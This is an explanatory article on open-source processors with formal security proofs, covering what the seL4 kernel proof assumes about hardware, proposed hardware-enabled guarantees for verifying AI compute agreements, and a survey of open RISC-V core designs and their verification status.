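# Open-source processors with formal security proofs

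## What the seL4 proof establishes and what it assumes about the hardware

An open-source processor is one whose design files anyone can download, read and build from. A formal security proof is a mathematical proof, with every step checked by a computer, that the design has a stated security property. Much of the interest in processors with such proofs comes from software, where a proof of this kind already exists. On 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, researchers finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification says. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, so a single mistake in it can undo the protection of everything else. The proof holds only if the processor also works as specified, which remains an assumption.

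### The layers between a program and the chip

seL4 is written in C, which a compiler translates into a binary, a string of numbers that encode machine instructions. The instruction set architecture (ISA) is the published set of rules that defines what each instruction does. Software relies on these rules, and a processor must conform to them. The RISC-V ISA, for example, has an "add" instruction that puts the sum of two registers (storage cells inside the processor) into a third. An ISA also defines the mechanisms that a kernel uses for protection, mainly a privileged mode reserved for the kernel and page tables, which list the parts of memory that each program may access. Unlike Arm and Intel's x86, the other ISAs relevant here, RISC-V is open, so anyone may build a processor for it without paying royalties.

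The microarchitecture, the layer below the ISA, is the way a particular processor carries out the ISA's rules. Two RISC-V chips can run the same binary and reach the same results even if one finishes each instruction before starting the next and the other works on many at once in a pipeline, keeps copies of recent data in a cache and predicts which way the program will branch. Engineers describe the microarchitecture in a register-transfer-level (RTL) design, source code that specifies what each register holds after every clock cycle. Software tools turn the RTL design into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a layout, the geometric pattern of those gates and wires. A factory reproduces the layout in silicon. Customers usually buy a whole system-on-chip (SoC), which combines processor cores with memories, interconnect, peripherals and firmware.

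The seL4 proof runs from a specification above the C code down to the binary, which it interprets through a mathematical model of the ISA. It does not cover the microarchitecture or anything below it, so it cannot rule out errors in those layers.

### Specifications, proof tools and two kinds of property

A formal specification states in unambiguous mathematical language what a system must do. A specification for a sorting routine might require the output to contain the same items as the input, with no item smaller than the one before it.

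Engineers have two main kinds of tool for showing that a system meets such a statement. A model checker takes a circuit and a property, say that two traffic lights are never green together, and automatically searches for a proof or a sequence of steps that ends with both lights green. Model checkers can treat many states at once, but they often run out of time or memory on large designs. A circuit with just 300 one-bit registers has up to 2^300 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a person or an AI model writes the argument and the program checks it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that the seL4 team worked almost entirely in Isabelle because interactive proof, though it demands human effort and invention, is not restricted to particular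 properties or to a finite, searchable number of states. Isabelle's developers also kept the code on which soundness depends in a small core, and the program can export a proof for a separate, simpler checker.

The central seL4 theorem is a refinement, a proof that the specification allows everything the implementation can do. For example, if a specification lets a memory manager hand out any free block, code that always hands out the lowest-numbered free block refines it, but code that sometimes hands out a block already in use does not. Once refinement is proved, anything true of every behaviour the specification allows is also true of the implementation, so later proofs can work with the specification, which is simpler.

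The refinement proof alone does not guarantee secrecy. If the memory manager chose among the free blocks according to another program's password, the proof would still hold because the specification allows each choice, but anyone who saw the block numbers would learn something about the password. Noninterference rules this out by requiring that nothing an observer can see depends on a secret. If the system runs once with the password "apple" and once with "grape", with everything else equal, the observer must see exactly the same thing both times. The second, hypothetical run is necessary because, as Klein and colleagues point out, a single run shows only that a program's state has changed and not what the program has learned.

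The trusted base is everything unproven that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Gernot Heiser, a professor at UNSW Sydney and a co-author of the seL4 proof, describes it in *seL4 is verified on RISC-V!* (2020) as the part of a system for which "there is no Plan B if it fails".

### From the specification to the binary

seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that its designers left out everything that can run as an ordinary program. File systems, networking and device drivers all sit outside it. About 10,000 lines remain, against tens of millions in Linux, and their main job is to keep programs apart. The kernel does this with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that it stores on each program's behalf. A program can use a page of memory or send a message only if it has the capability for it.

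The abstract specification is the most general description of the kernel. It defines how a program encodes a request and what effect each request has, but not how the kernel produces that effect. An executable specification, which a tool generated from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team then wrote the C code by hand, for speed. They proved in Isabelle that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Together, these proofs establish the kernel's functional correctness, meaning that the C code behaves only as the abstract specification allows.

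If its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that the kernel cannot crash, follow a null pointer, enter an endless loop or malfunction because of a malformed request. Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call. One example is that a reference to a thread record always points to a thread record. The team proved more than 150 invariants. The refinement argument between the two specifications took at most a fifth of the effort.

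A theorem about C code still leaves the compiler in the trusted base, and the team's compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The team checks GCC's output instead of proving GCC correct, which replaces the compiler in the trusted base with a much smaller checking tool. One tool reads the finished binary into another proof assistant, HOL4, where a formal model of the Arm ISA from Cambridge defines what the instructions do. The toolchain then translates the binary and the C code into a common graph notation, and two automatic solvers for logical formulas, Z3 and SONOLAR, show function by function that the binary refines the C code. By 2014 this worked for every function in the original proof when GCC optimised lightly, apart from the hardware-access routines that the team already took on trust. At the stronger setting that developers normally use, it worked for 214 of 266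 functions.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Klein and colleagues largely accept the criticism that an implementation proof shows only that the code has no more bugs than its specification. Such a proof is worth little if the specification is insecure, so they also proved security properties of the abstract specification, which refinement carries down to the code.

Both security proofs start from an access policy. The system's designer gives each program and its memory a shared label, then specifies which rights, such as Read, Write or Send, each label has to others. Integrity means that, whatever call a program makes, the kernel changes only what the policy allows that program to change. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that no untrusted program can gain rights beyond the policy, so integrity still holds at the next call. Among other conditions, the policy may not let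 one label pass capabilities to another.

The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference and compares pairs of entire runs. Fixed rules determine from the access policy which parts of the system may pass information to which others. The theorem applies between domains that the kernel runs on a preset schedule, because a scheduler that reacted to what programs do could itself be used to pass information. Until mid-2026, the kernel had a single schedule, which was compiled in and could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since verified a version that can load new schedules while the system runs.

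### What it cost and which processors it covers

In *seL4* (2026), Heiser puts the first proof of functional correctness at 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools, and 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group behind the kernel, gives a figure of about 25 person-years for design, documentation, programming and proof together. The later proofs of integrity and authority confinement took only 7.4 person-months and 10,500 lines, because the team could prove these properties of the abstract specification and use refinement to extend them to the code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser adds that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. AI may change the effort required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the model Claude proved security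 properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

A proof for one ISA does not automatically apply to another, and its coverage also depends on the kernel's build options. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results from Proofcraft and with the binary proofs in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. Hypervisor mode lets seL4 host complete guest operating systems. The mixed-criticality version adds strict limits on processor time for machines such as cars, where critical and less critical tasks share a processor.

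| Processor and kernel version | Example platform | C code meets specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | i.MX 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Tegra TK1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Tegra X2 | yes | no | yes | yes (August 2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V | HiFive | yes | yes | yes | yes (December 2021) |
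| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | HiFive | yes (June 2026) | no | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | generic | yes | no | no | no |

RISC-V has therefore had the full set of proofs since 2021 (Trustworthy Systems, *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*). All these proofs cover only a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to chips on which each core runs its own copy of the kernel, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives a completion date of the third quarter of 2028.

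### What the proof takes for granted

In the original seL4 proof, Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management, and hardware were correct. On two ISAs, the binary proof has since removed the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the remaining assumptions, nearly all of which involve the hardware.

The broadest assumption is that the processor executes instructions as the formal model predicts, within its operating limits and with nobody tampering with it. Arm and RISC-V now both have formal ISA specifications, and the binary proof links to them, but Heiser stresses that nothing guarantees that a given processor conforms to its ISA. Klein and colleagues remark that the lists of known errors are often the longer sections of processor manuals. One of the team's development boards kept producing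 interrupts that the model ruled out. A small change to the model can account for a known error like this, but not for an unknown one. Physical effects such as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, also void the guarantee.

The proof assumes that the kernel's roughly 340 lines of hand-written Arm assembly, which handle entering and leaving the kernel and direct access to the hardware, are correct. It also assumes that the kernel correctly switches from one program's registers to the next program's. The seL4 Foundation's release notes *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describe an error in this switching. On Arm processors in hypervisor mode, the kernel did not switch one register properly, so one thread could overwrite another's value. The error was also present in configurations with a proof.

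The proof does not model caches. It treats memory as a single store and assumes that cleaning or flushing a cache has no effect on the kernel's behaviour. That is true only if the kernel uses these operations correctly, and the same release notes describe a case in which it did not. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough capabilities could request a cache clean for a page that was no longer mapped, which caused a fault inside the kernel and crashed the system. The Foundation rated the error critical, and it was present in every earlier version, including the verified ones. The theorem remained valid because it assumed that such operations were harmless.

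The kernel uses memory management to protect itself and separate programs. It writes page tables, which a hardware unit called the MMU uses to translate addresses, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations for speed. If the kernel takes a page away from a program but a stale translation stays in the TLB, the program can go on using the page. The proof covers the page tables but assumes that the TLB is managed correctly. According to the thesis *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation*, all other major verified kernels do the same, because with a faithful TLB model even a simple memory read would change the state of the machine. A subtler gap is that the kernel's own memory accesses are also translated. The team proved conditions under which this makes no difference, but the logic did not force them to find every condition, and the Foundation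 admits that readers have to trust that they did.

Devices such as network controllers can write to memory without going through the processor's MMU. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave well, since a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. Many chips have a second translation unit, the IOMMU, to restrict them, but no verified configuration takes it into account. Anyone who needs such a device therefore has to verify its driver as well. The proof also excludes about 1,200 lines of boot code, since it begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state.

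The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can flow, which the Foundation says is false. The theorem covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. An ISA specifies what an instruction computes and deliberately omits how long it takes, so a theorem over an ISA model cannot rule out timing leaks. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) describes a simple example, in which a spy program fills the cache with its own data, lets another program run, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. The delay depends on how much of the cache the other program touched. seL4's developers have designed countermeasures, but *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) still listed formally verifying them among the next steps.

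The proof also assumes that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. The seL4 Foundation advises readers to worry about the other assumptions first, and experience supports the advice. The Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unproved code within verified configurations, including hardware assumptions. The Foundation is describing its own product, but the code is public, and a single counterexample would refute the claim about verified code.

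### What a hardware counterpart would have to contain

A comparable proof for a processor would need a formal ISA as its specification. The implementation would be the RTL design, which corresponds to seL4's C code. The ISA would have to include privileged mode, page tables and the TLB, interrupts, and cache maintenance, because a kernel depends on them. A proof about only arithmetic and branches would leave most of the assumptions above in place.

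A processor proof would need to establish at least functional correctness, meaning that the RTL design refines the ISA and so computes the results the ISA prescribes, however long it takes. Secrecy would also require noninterference, because functional correctness leaves timing open. Noninterference would be measured against a leakage contract, which is an ISA specification that also states which events may influence timing. The trusted base would contain the proof checker and the mathematical meaning that the prover gives to the hardware language. It would also contain the tools and the factory that turn RTL into silicon, unless someone checks their output as the seL4 team checks GCC's.

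In the 2020 slides, Heiser marks the formal ISA specification beneath the binary proof as the future link to verified hardware. The kernel proof and the processor proof would have to use the same ISA specification, or their two versions would have to be proved to agree. seL4's machine model currently leaves out caches and the TLB. A processor proof could discharge the assumption about instructions directly, but the assumptions about caches and address translation would need new proof work on the kernel's side as well.

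## Why a proved, open processor is wanted

People who already have proved software most want a proved processor, because their guarantees don't cover the hardware. With most commercial chips, outsiders cannot even check the design for bugs. DornerWorks, an engineering company that builds systems on the seL4 kernel, explains that the kernel's proof makes "generous assumptions" about hardware because common processor architectures are proprietary and often contain undocumented functions.

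Because the RISC-V ISA is open, ETH Zurich could publish a processor core for it, CVA6, then called Ariane. The German company HENSOLDT Cyber, in which Heiser declares an interest, built a chip from the core and paid for the proof of seL4 on RISC-V. Openness also lets kernel developers change the hardware. After failing to persuade manufacturers to give operating systems better ways to stop timing leaks, Heiser worked out a small change with the core's designers.

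Reading published source code can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain, so Heiser values a proof more. In June 2020 he bet that a verified RISC-V implementation was "only a few years away". A reader replied that a textbook proof of a complete machine might already achieve most of this. Heiser answered that the work was impressive but covered a toy ISA and an even simpler kernel.

A processor proof would move the bottom level of assumptions down from the ISA to the match between the RTL design and the silicon. The seL4 Foundation accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that engineers have to validate them by other means.

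### The cost of an error in silicon

A developer who finds a bug in a kernel can often release a fix within days, but a chip maker has to produce new masks, wait months for the factory and then replace the part in every customer's machine.

In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of prime numbers when a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor gave him a wrong answer. The Pentium divided in steps. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient, a whole number from −2 to 2, in a table built into the chip. It then subtracted that digit times the divisor from the remainder. Five cells in the table contained 0 instead of 2. When a division landed on one of them, the chip subtracted nothing, which left the remainder too large for later digits to correct. Dividing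 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel estimated that one in nine billion random pairs of numbers would trigger the error, so random tests had little chance of finding it. At first, the company offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. In December 1994, after weeks of public anger and IBM's decision to stop shipping Pentium computers, Intel offered to replace any affected chip. It took a $475 million charge. Later Intel processors load small corrections, called microcode updates, when they start. These can work around some errors, but they cannot change a faulty circuit.

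A proof of functional correctness covers every pair of numbers, so completing one for the Pentium's divider would have exposed the five cells. Intel later formally verified the arithmetic circuits of newer processors, but in private, so the Pentium bug is good evidence for the value of proof but not much evidence for openness.

### Parties that do not trust each other

If a processor's RTL design, specification and proof are all published, anyone can rerun the proof checker on their own machine, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Customers of a company that proves its divider correct in private have to take its word. Even with a published proof, each party still has to agree that the specification captures what it wants, and someone has to compare the manufactured chip with the design.

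The most developed version of this argument comes from AI governance. Governments that fear dangerous AI systems might agree to limit how much computation anyone uses to train one, and each would want evidence that the others comply. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that inspections thorough enough to provide this evidence could expose national security secrets and speed up the transfer of technology between rivals. They add that the major powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trust.

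A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed hardware substitute for the inspector. It would put each AI accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, that trains and runs AI models) in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would monitor the accelerator and sign statements about its use, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the accelerator when a licence expires. The researcher David Dalrymple originated the idea, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 reports on it.

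### What the guarantee processor would monitor

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider five sources of evidence: the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its built-in performance counters and its power use. When several of these are checked together, a cheat has to keep them all consistent. Petrie and Aarne favour a design they call an interlock, which puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, so that nobody needs to trust the accelerator's internals. A promising place for it is the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre, because companies other than the accelerator's maker can replace that component.

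The guarantee processor would also recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to double-check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would make it a substantial processor.

Counting the operations behind a model is hard because thousands of accelerators exchange intermediate results. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to reach 5,000, though only 3,000 operations had taken place. In the proposed scheme, each interlock keeps a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches the whole list to whatever it sends. The receiver adds any new entries and, where both lists have an entry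 for the same accelerator, keeps the larger one. A list for a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still disguise computation by feeding the results of one training run into another as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to vouch for outside data or delay its use. If the chips halt a run at 10^26 operations and a restart from saved results takes three months, a run of 10^27 operations needs about ten restarts, or thirty months.

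### Which of its functions need proof

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open and auditable, and they list an open-source design among the deliverables, but they do not ask for a proof. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. Dalrymple's original vision was stricter, calling for a device with no software bugs and for rules limiting what later updates could do. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, partly because a bottom layer of firmware that can never be updated would have to be perfectly correct from the start. The need for perfect correctness is also the strongest reason to want a proof of that layer.

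Stated as theorems, the main requirements would look roughly like this:

| Function | Failure that matters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Accept firmware updates | One state installs its own rules | No firmware runs without valid signatures from the required number of different parties |
| Count operations | A large training run passes for a small one | The logged total never falls below what the measurements imply |
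| Sign certificates | An attacker learns the signing key and forges certificates | Apart from the signatures, nothing an outsider can observe depends on the key |
| Protect the owner's secrets | Model weights or training data leak to a rival | What leaves the device depends on the workload only through the agreed statement |
| Execute instructions | A hidden instruction or trigger value switches off the checks | The RTL design refines the ISA |

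A small mistake in the update check could defeat its purpose. Petrie and Aarne give about twenty lines of pseudocode that count how many different authorised parties have validly signed an update. If the code counted signatures instead of parties, a single state could sign five times and be counted as five states. A proof of these twenty lines would be short, but like seL4's proof, it would hold only if the processor, here a smaller one, executes the code correctly.

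Some of what governments want to know cannot be proved. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip cannot detect intent, because searching for security holes takes the same computation whether the user means to fix or exploit them. Many notions of a "safe" model are also too vague to write as a specification.

### Why rival states would want the design in the open

States bound by an agreement may also help design and make the device that checks their compliance. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a state could plant a weakness in the device that lets it evade the rules. A planted weakness could also let it sabotage a rival's accelerators with small, unpredictable errors, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges.

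They suggest several ways to rule out backdoors. The designers could publish everything and let each party compare the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. This is realistic because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an accelerator and publishing it would give away no trade secrets. The designers could also run the checks on an FPGA, a chip with a regular structure that its owner configures after manufacture, which may make physical irregularities easier to spot. Or they could use three guarantee processors from different makers and accept the majority result. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing open designs for security hardware.

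### How ready the technology is

Early expectations for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) were too high. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a consolidated effort. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 mechanisms and placed flexHEG under "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype from 2025 or earlier, but it measured an accelerator's power use from outside rather than acting as an interlock on the data path.

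Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment. If the firms had begun in earnest in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne thought that a version fitted to existing accelerators might arrive in two to four years if integration proved easy. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year public programme, at about $30 million, just to reach a mature prototype. Older chips add a further delay because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, they would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

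Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about monitoring, and their reasoning makes the guarantee processor less important. They consider it technically sufficient to gather all AI accelerators into declared sites and watch them with inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and reruns of declared work. If doubt remains, a complete shutdown is still possible, because a site's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. On this view, a trustworthy chip mainly makes an agreement cheaper and easier to accept, because permitted work can continue without a shutdown.

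They see hidden data centres as the weak point. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though its search covered only large sites and it could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Even a perfect proof of the guarantee processor would not help with accelerators that don't contain that processor.

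### Which attacks a proof would have stopped

Petrie and Aarne list six kinds of attack on a flexHEG device. A proof would rule out exploitable firmware bugs if it covered the firmware as well as the processor. It would also expose a backdoor in the RTL design, because a design that does something the specification forbids cannot be proved to refine it. It would not help against a backdoor added at the factory, physical tampering, stolen authorisation keys, a secret link between two supposedly separate clusters, or a rule drafted so badly that it allows a workload it was meant to forbid.

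Intel's SGX is a processor feature meant to keep a program's data secret even from the operating system, and Ansari cites the repeated attacks on it as a warning. Two of them, Foreshadow and SGAxe, extracted secrets through side effects of speculative execution, as the better-known Spectre and Meltdown attacks did. A proof of functional correctness would not have stopped either one, but a proof that also covered such leaks might have. A third attack, Plundervolt, lowered the processor's supply voltage until calculations inside the protected area went wrong. A proof about the RTL design cannot rule this out, because at such a voltage the circuit no longer behaves as the design specifies.

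Formal proof is strongest against attacks that take almost no effort to repeat, which helps justify its expense. Petrie and Aarne observe that a state that found a flaw in a device's logic could develop a method to exploit it across its whole fleet of accelerators. A physical attack takes time and equipment for each device, and evading a licence rule might require modifying thousands or millions of them. Proof loses this advantage when the attacker wants to steal a model, because physically opening one device may be enough.

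Physical protection therefore limits what a proof can achieve here. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. Ansari concludes that designers should aim for devices that reveal tampering to inspectors, as seals and cameras do in nuclear inspections, rather than devices that nobody can open.

### Openness or inspection under agreement

Two states that need to check a single device could also do so without publishing its design. Petrie and colleagues describe an interim stage in which one side shares design documents and source code with the other side's experts, who review each design decision and take sample chips apart to see whether they match. A proof would make this easier, because the experts could run a proof checker on the confidential design in a jointly controlled room and leave with only the result.

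But anyone who relies on a proof has to be able to read the specification to know what has been proved. Petrie and Aarne mention that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped the company's cars pass emissions tests by deception. A proof that the engine software met Volkswagen's internal specification would have succeeded, because the deception was intended.

Publishing the whole design becomes more valuable as more parties join an agreement, because each new member would otherwise have to negotiate access, and negotiate again after each update. An open design also lets several manufacturers build the same device, and lets researchers outside government look for mistakes in the specification. IFP similarly argues that people come to trust security hardware when they can test it themselves.

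Openness does not make the proof easy. Intel published the source code of its TDX Module, firmware that protects customers' virtual machines from the cloud provider that runs them. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* reports that this enabled outside research but that "open source alone does not make verification tractable". Standard software tools cannot handle the specialised instructions, and the firmware's behaviour depends on internal hardware state. More open code would still help people who build the tools. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026), a study of the same module, lists the shortage of open-source examples among the obstacles to verifying firmware.

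### Four views on how to get there

Some engineers would prove existing cores. *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (Design & Reuse) describes how a team checked an open Microsoft core against its formal ISA specification. Others would build cores for proof from the start. *heRVé* (2025) presents a RISC-V processor written inside the proof assistant Rocq, and Vijayaraghavan (2025), in *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*, plans to verify a pipelined processor together with its operating system. A more modest approach is to prove only a small device, such as a flexHEG guarantee processor, and use it to supervise a large unproved chip. Those who put manufacture and physical protection first can point out that a correct design does not prevent tampering by well-resourced attackers, which *Hardware-Enabled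 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists first among its open challenges.

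## The open-source processor designs that exist

About a dozen published designs can serve as the starting point for an open processor with a proof, and nearly all of them use the RISC-V ISA. They vary enormously in size. An in-order core executes instructions in the order the program lists them. An out-of-order core executes later instructions while earlier ones wait for data, which makes it faster but much more complicated. The table shows the status of the main designs in December 2026.

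| Design | Steward | Type | Made in silicon? | Complete proof that it follows its ISA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERV | Olof Kindgren | 32-bit, works on one bit at a time | yes | none known |
| PicoRV32 | Claire Wolf, YosysHQ | 32-bit, very small | yes | none known |
| Ibex | lowRISC | 32-bit, in-order | yes, in OpenTitan chips | yes, with caveats |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | Microsoft, lowRISC | 32-bit, in-order, checks every pointer | yes, in ICENI (2026) | yes, with caveats |
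| Caliptra | CHIPS Alliance | security block with a 32-bit core | only as part of larger chips | none known |
| Rocket | UC Berkeley | 64-bit, in-order, runs Linux | yes | none known |
| CVA6 | OpenHW Group | 64-bit, in-order, runs Linux | yes, in several chips | none known |
| BOOM | UC Berkeley | 64-bit, out-of-order, runs Linux | research chips | none known |
| openC910 | T-Head (Alibaba) | 64-bit, out-of-order, runs Linux | yes, but the chips differ from the source | none known |
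| XiangShan | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 64-bit, out-of-order, high-performance | earlier generations | none known |
| Slice-1 | Fursoy | 64-bit, out-of-order, runs Linux | no, simulation only | none known |

Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex, the two cores with a complete proof, cannot run seL4 because they are microcontroller cores without an MMU, which seL4 needs to keep programs apart. CVA6 runs seL4 but has no complete proof.

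### Small cores and security chips

SERV is a tiny circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers one bit at a time, so an addition takes at least 32 clock cycles. PicoRV32 is larger and faster. Claire Wolf, who wrote it, also wrote riscv-formal, a public set of checks that a model checker can run against each RISC-V instruction. These checks normally cover runs up to a fixed number of cycles, so they can miss a bug that takes longer to appear.

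Ibex matters more in practice because it is the processor inside OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust. A root of trust is the part of a machine that starts first and checks that the software loaded after it is authorised. Google launched the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a British non-profit company. The main version, Earl Grey, contains 34 different blocks, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's RTL Freeze*. The blocks include encryption accelerators and an Ibex core in lockstep. Two copies of the core execute the same instructions, and the chip raises an alarm if their outputs differ.

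The chip maker Nuvoton began producing the OpenTitan chip in February 2025. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that its data centres would start using it later that year. Two other versions of OpenTitan are built into larger chips. Rivos has announced that its server processors use one, Darjeeling, and lowRISC offers the other, Peppermint, for wearables and similar small devices.

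Google bases its confidence in Earl Grey mainly on testing. More than 40,000 tests run every night, and together they cover over 90% of the design by the industry's usual measures. Those measures track which parts of a design the tests have exercised, not whether those parts give the right answer for every input. For example, tests could have exercised every line of the Pentium's divider and still missed the five wrong entries in its lookup table.

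Caliptra is also a root of trust, but chip makers build it into data-centre processors and accelerators instead of buying it as a separate part. It reuses some of OpenTitan's blocks.

CHERIoT-Ibex is a version of Ibex in which every pointer carries bounds and permissions that the hardware checks. A program that tries to read past the end of a buffer triggers an error instead of reading the adjacent data. The first chip with this core, SCI Semiconductor's ICENI, had been manufactured by March 2026 and runs at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded SCI Semiconductor. *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) describes a plan to publish a complete microcontroller design around the core.

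bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a newer, "mostly-open" security chip for a 22 nm process. The chip comes closer to what seL4 needs because it has virtual memory, which small processors usually lack. The post traces this omission to the 1990s, when a typical small device had too little memory to hold even a page table.

### Cores that run Linux

Besides being used in the HENSOLDT Cyber chip, CVA6 is the main core of Basilisk, a 2025 research chip, and the host core of Picobello, a 7 nm design with 144 smaller RISC-V cores. Researchers who develop verification tools often test them on Rocket and BOOM, both from Berkeley, partly because they can try a method on Rocket, the simpler core, before trying it on BOOM.

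XiangShan is the most ambitious of the established designs. A commenter in Bogdanp's thread *Berkeley Out-of-Order RISC-V Processor (Boom)* says it is the fastest open-source processor and outperforms the proprietary RISC-V chips on sale, but concedes that this compares source code still in development with finished products.

New designs now appear often. *Fursoy's Slice-1 Is a Fully-Open 64-bit RISC-V Chip Design* (Halfacree, November 2026) describes a core that can start two instructions per cycle and boots Linux in simulation. Its developer had not yet tried it on an FPGA. The expected speed of 500 MHz is based on the Nangate 45 nm library, which universities use for teaching and research and no factory manufactures. Veryl's *Heliodor* describes another out-of-order core, which runs Linux and passes RISC-V's official compatibility tests. The group uarchlabs is designing a core called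 Pacino that would start up to eight instructions at once, and it plans to publish the RTL and the AI prompts that helped produce it.

Having many open designs only partly helps formal verification, because a proof applies to one version of one design and the fast cores change constantly. Ibex, by contrast, is small and fairly stable, and a company has a reason to keep its proof up to date.

### What "open" covers

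A chip with an open ISA can have a closed RTL design, and even a chip with an open RTL design usually contains closed parts. *End-to-end open-source IC design* (Gürkaynak, 2025) separates the RTL design from two other things needed to make a chip: the software tools that turn the design into a layout, and the factory's process design kit. The kit contains rules, such as the minimum width of a wire, and models of how the transistors behave.

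A chip's RTL design, design tools and process design kit can each be open or closed independently. Picobello combines an open RTL design with commercial tools and a closed kit from the manufacturer TSMC. SeyrITA, an AI chip from the same group, uses mainly open tools with a closed kit. Basilisk's design, tools and kit are all open.

Designers also need ready-made blocks, such as memories, clock generators and the circuits that drive external memory chips. Many of these depend on details of a particular factory process, so their owners cannot simply publish them. Gürkaynak's group designed a clock generator in 2016 and has since adapted it to at least five processes. Other teams keep asking for it and the group would like to share it, but the design contains factory data covered by a non-disclosure agreement. One version also uses basic cells that now belong to the software company Synopsys,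 and the academic licences for the design tools generally forbid passing on their output. The group would need permission from all these companies to share the design.

Openness tends to stop at manufacturing, as with OpenTitan's Earl Grey. Its ISA is RISC-V, and anyone can download the RTL design, documentation and tests. A newcomer can simulate the design in Verilator, a free program, or load it onto an FPGA without a factory's data. Manufacturing the chip requires that data. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* explains that a company designing a real chip also needs memories and power circuits from the factory, analog parts and vendor-specific software, and that most of this is commercial or closed.

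The most important closed part is a block called the Analog Sensor Top. It supplies Earl Grey's clocks, internal voltages, reset signal and random bits, and contains the sensors that detect physical attacks. OpenTitan's public *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes how the block connects to the rest of the chip but not the circuits inside it. Nuvoton controls most of the settings for the block's defences.

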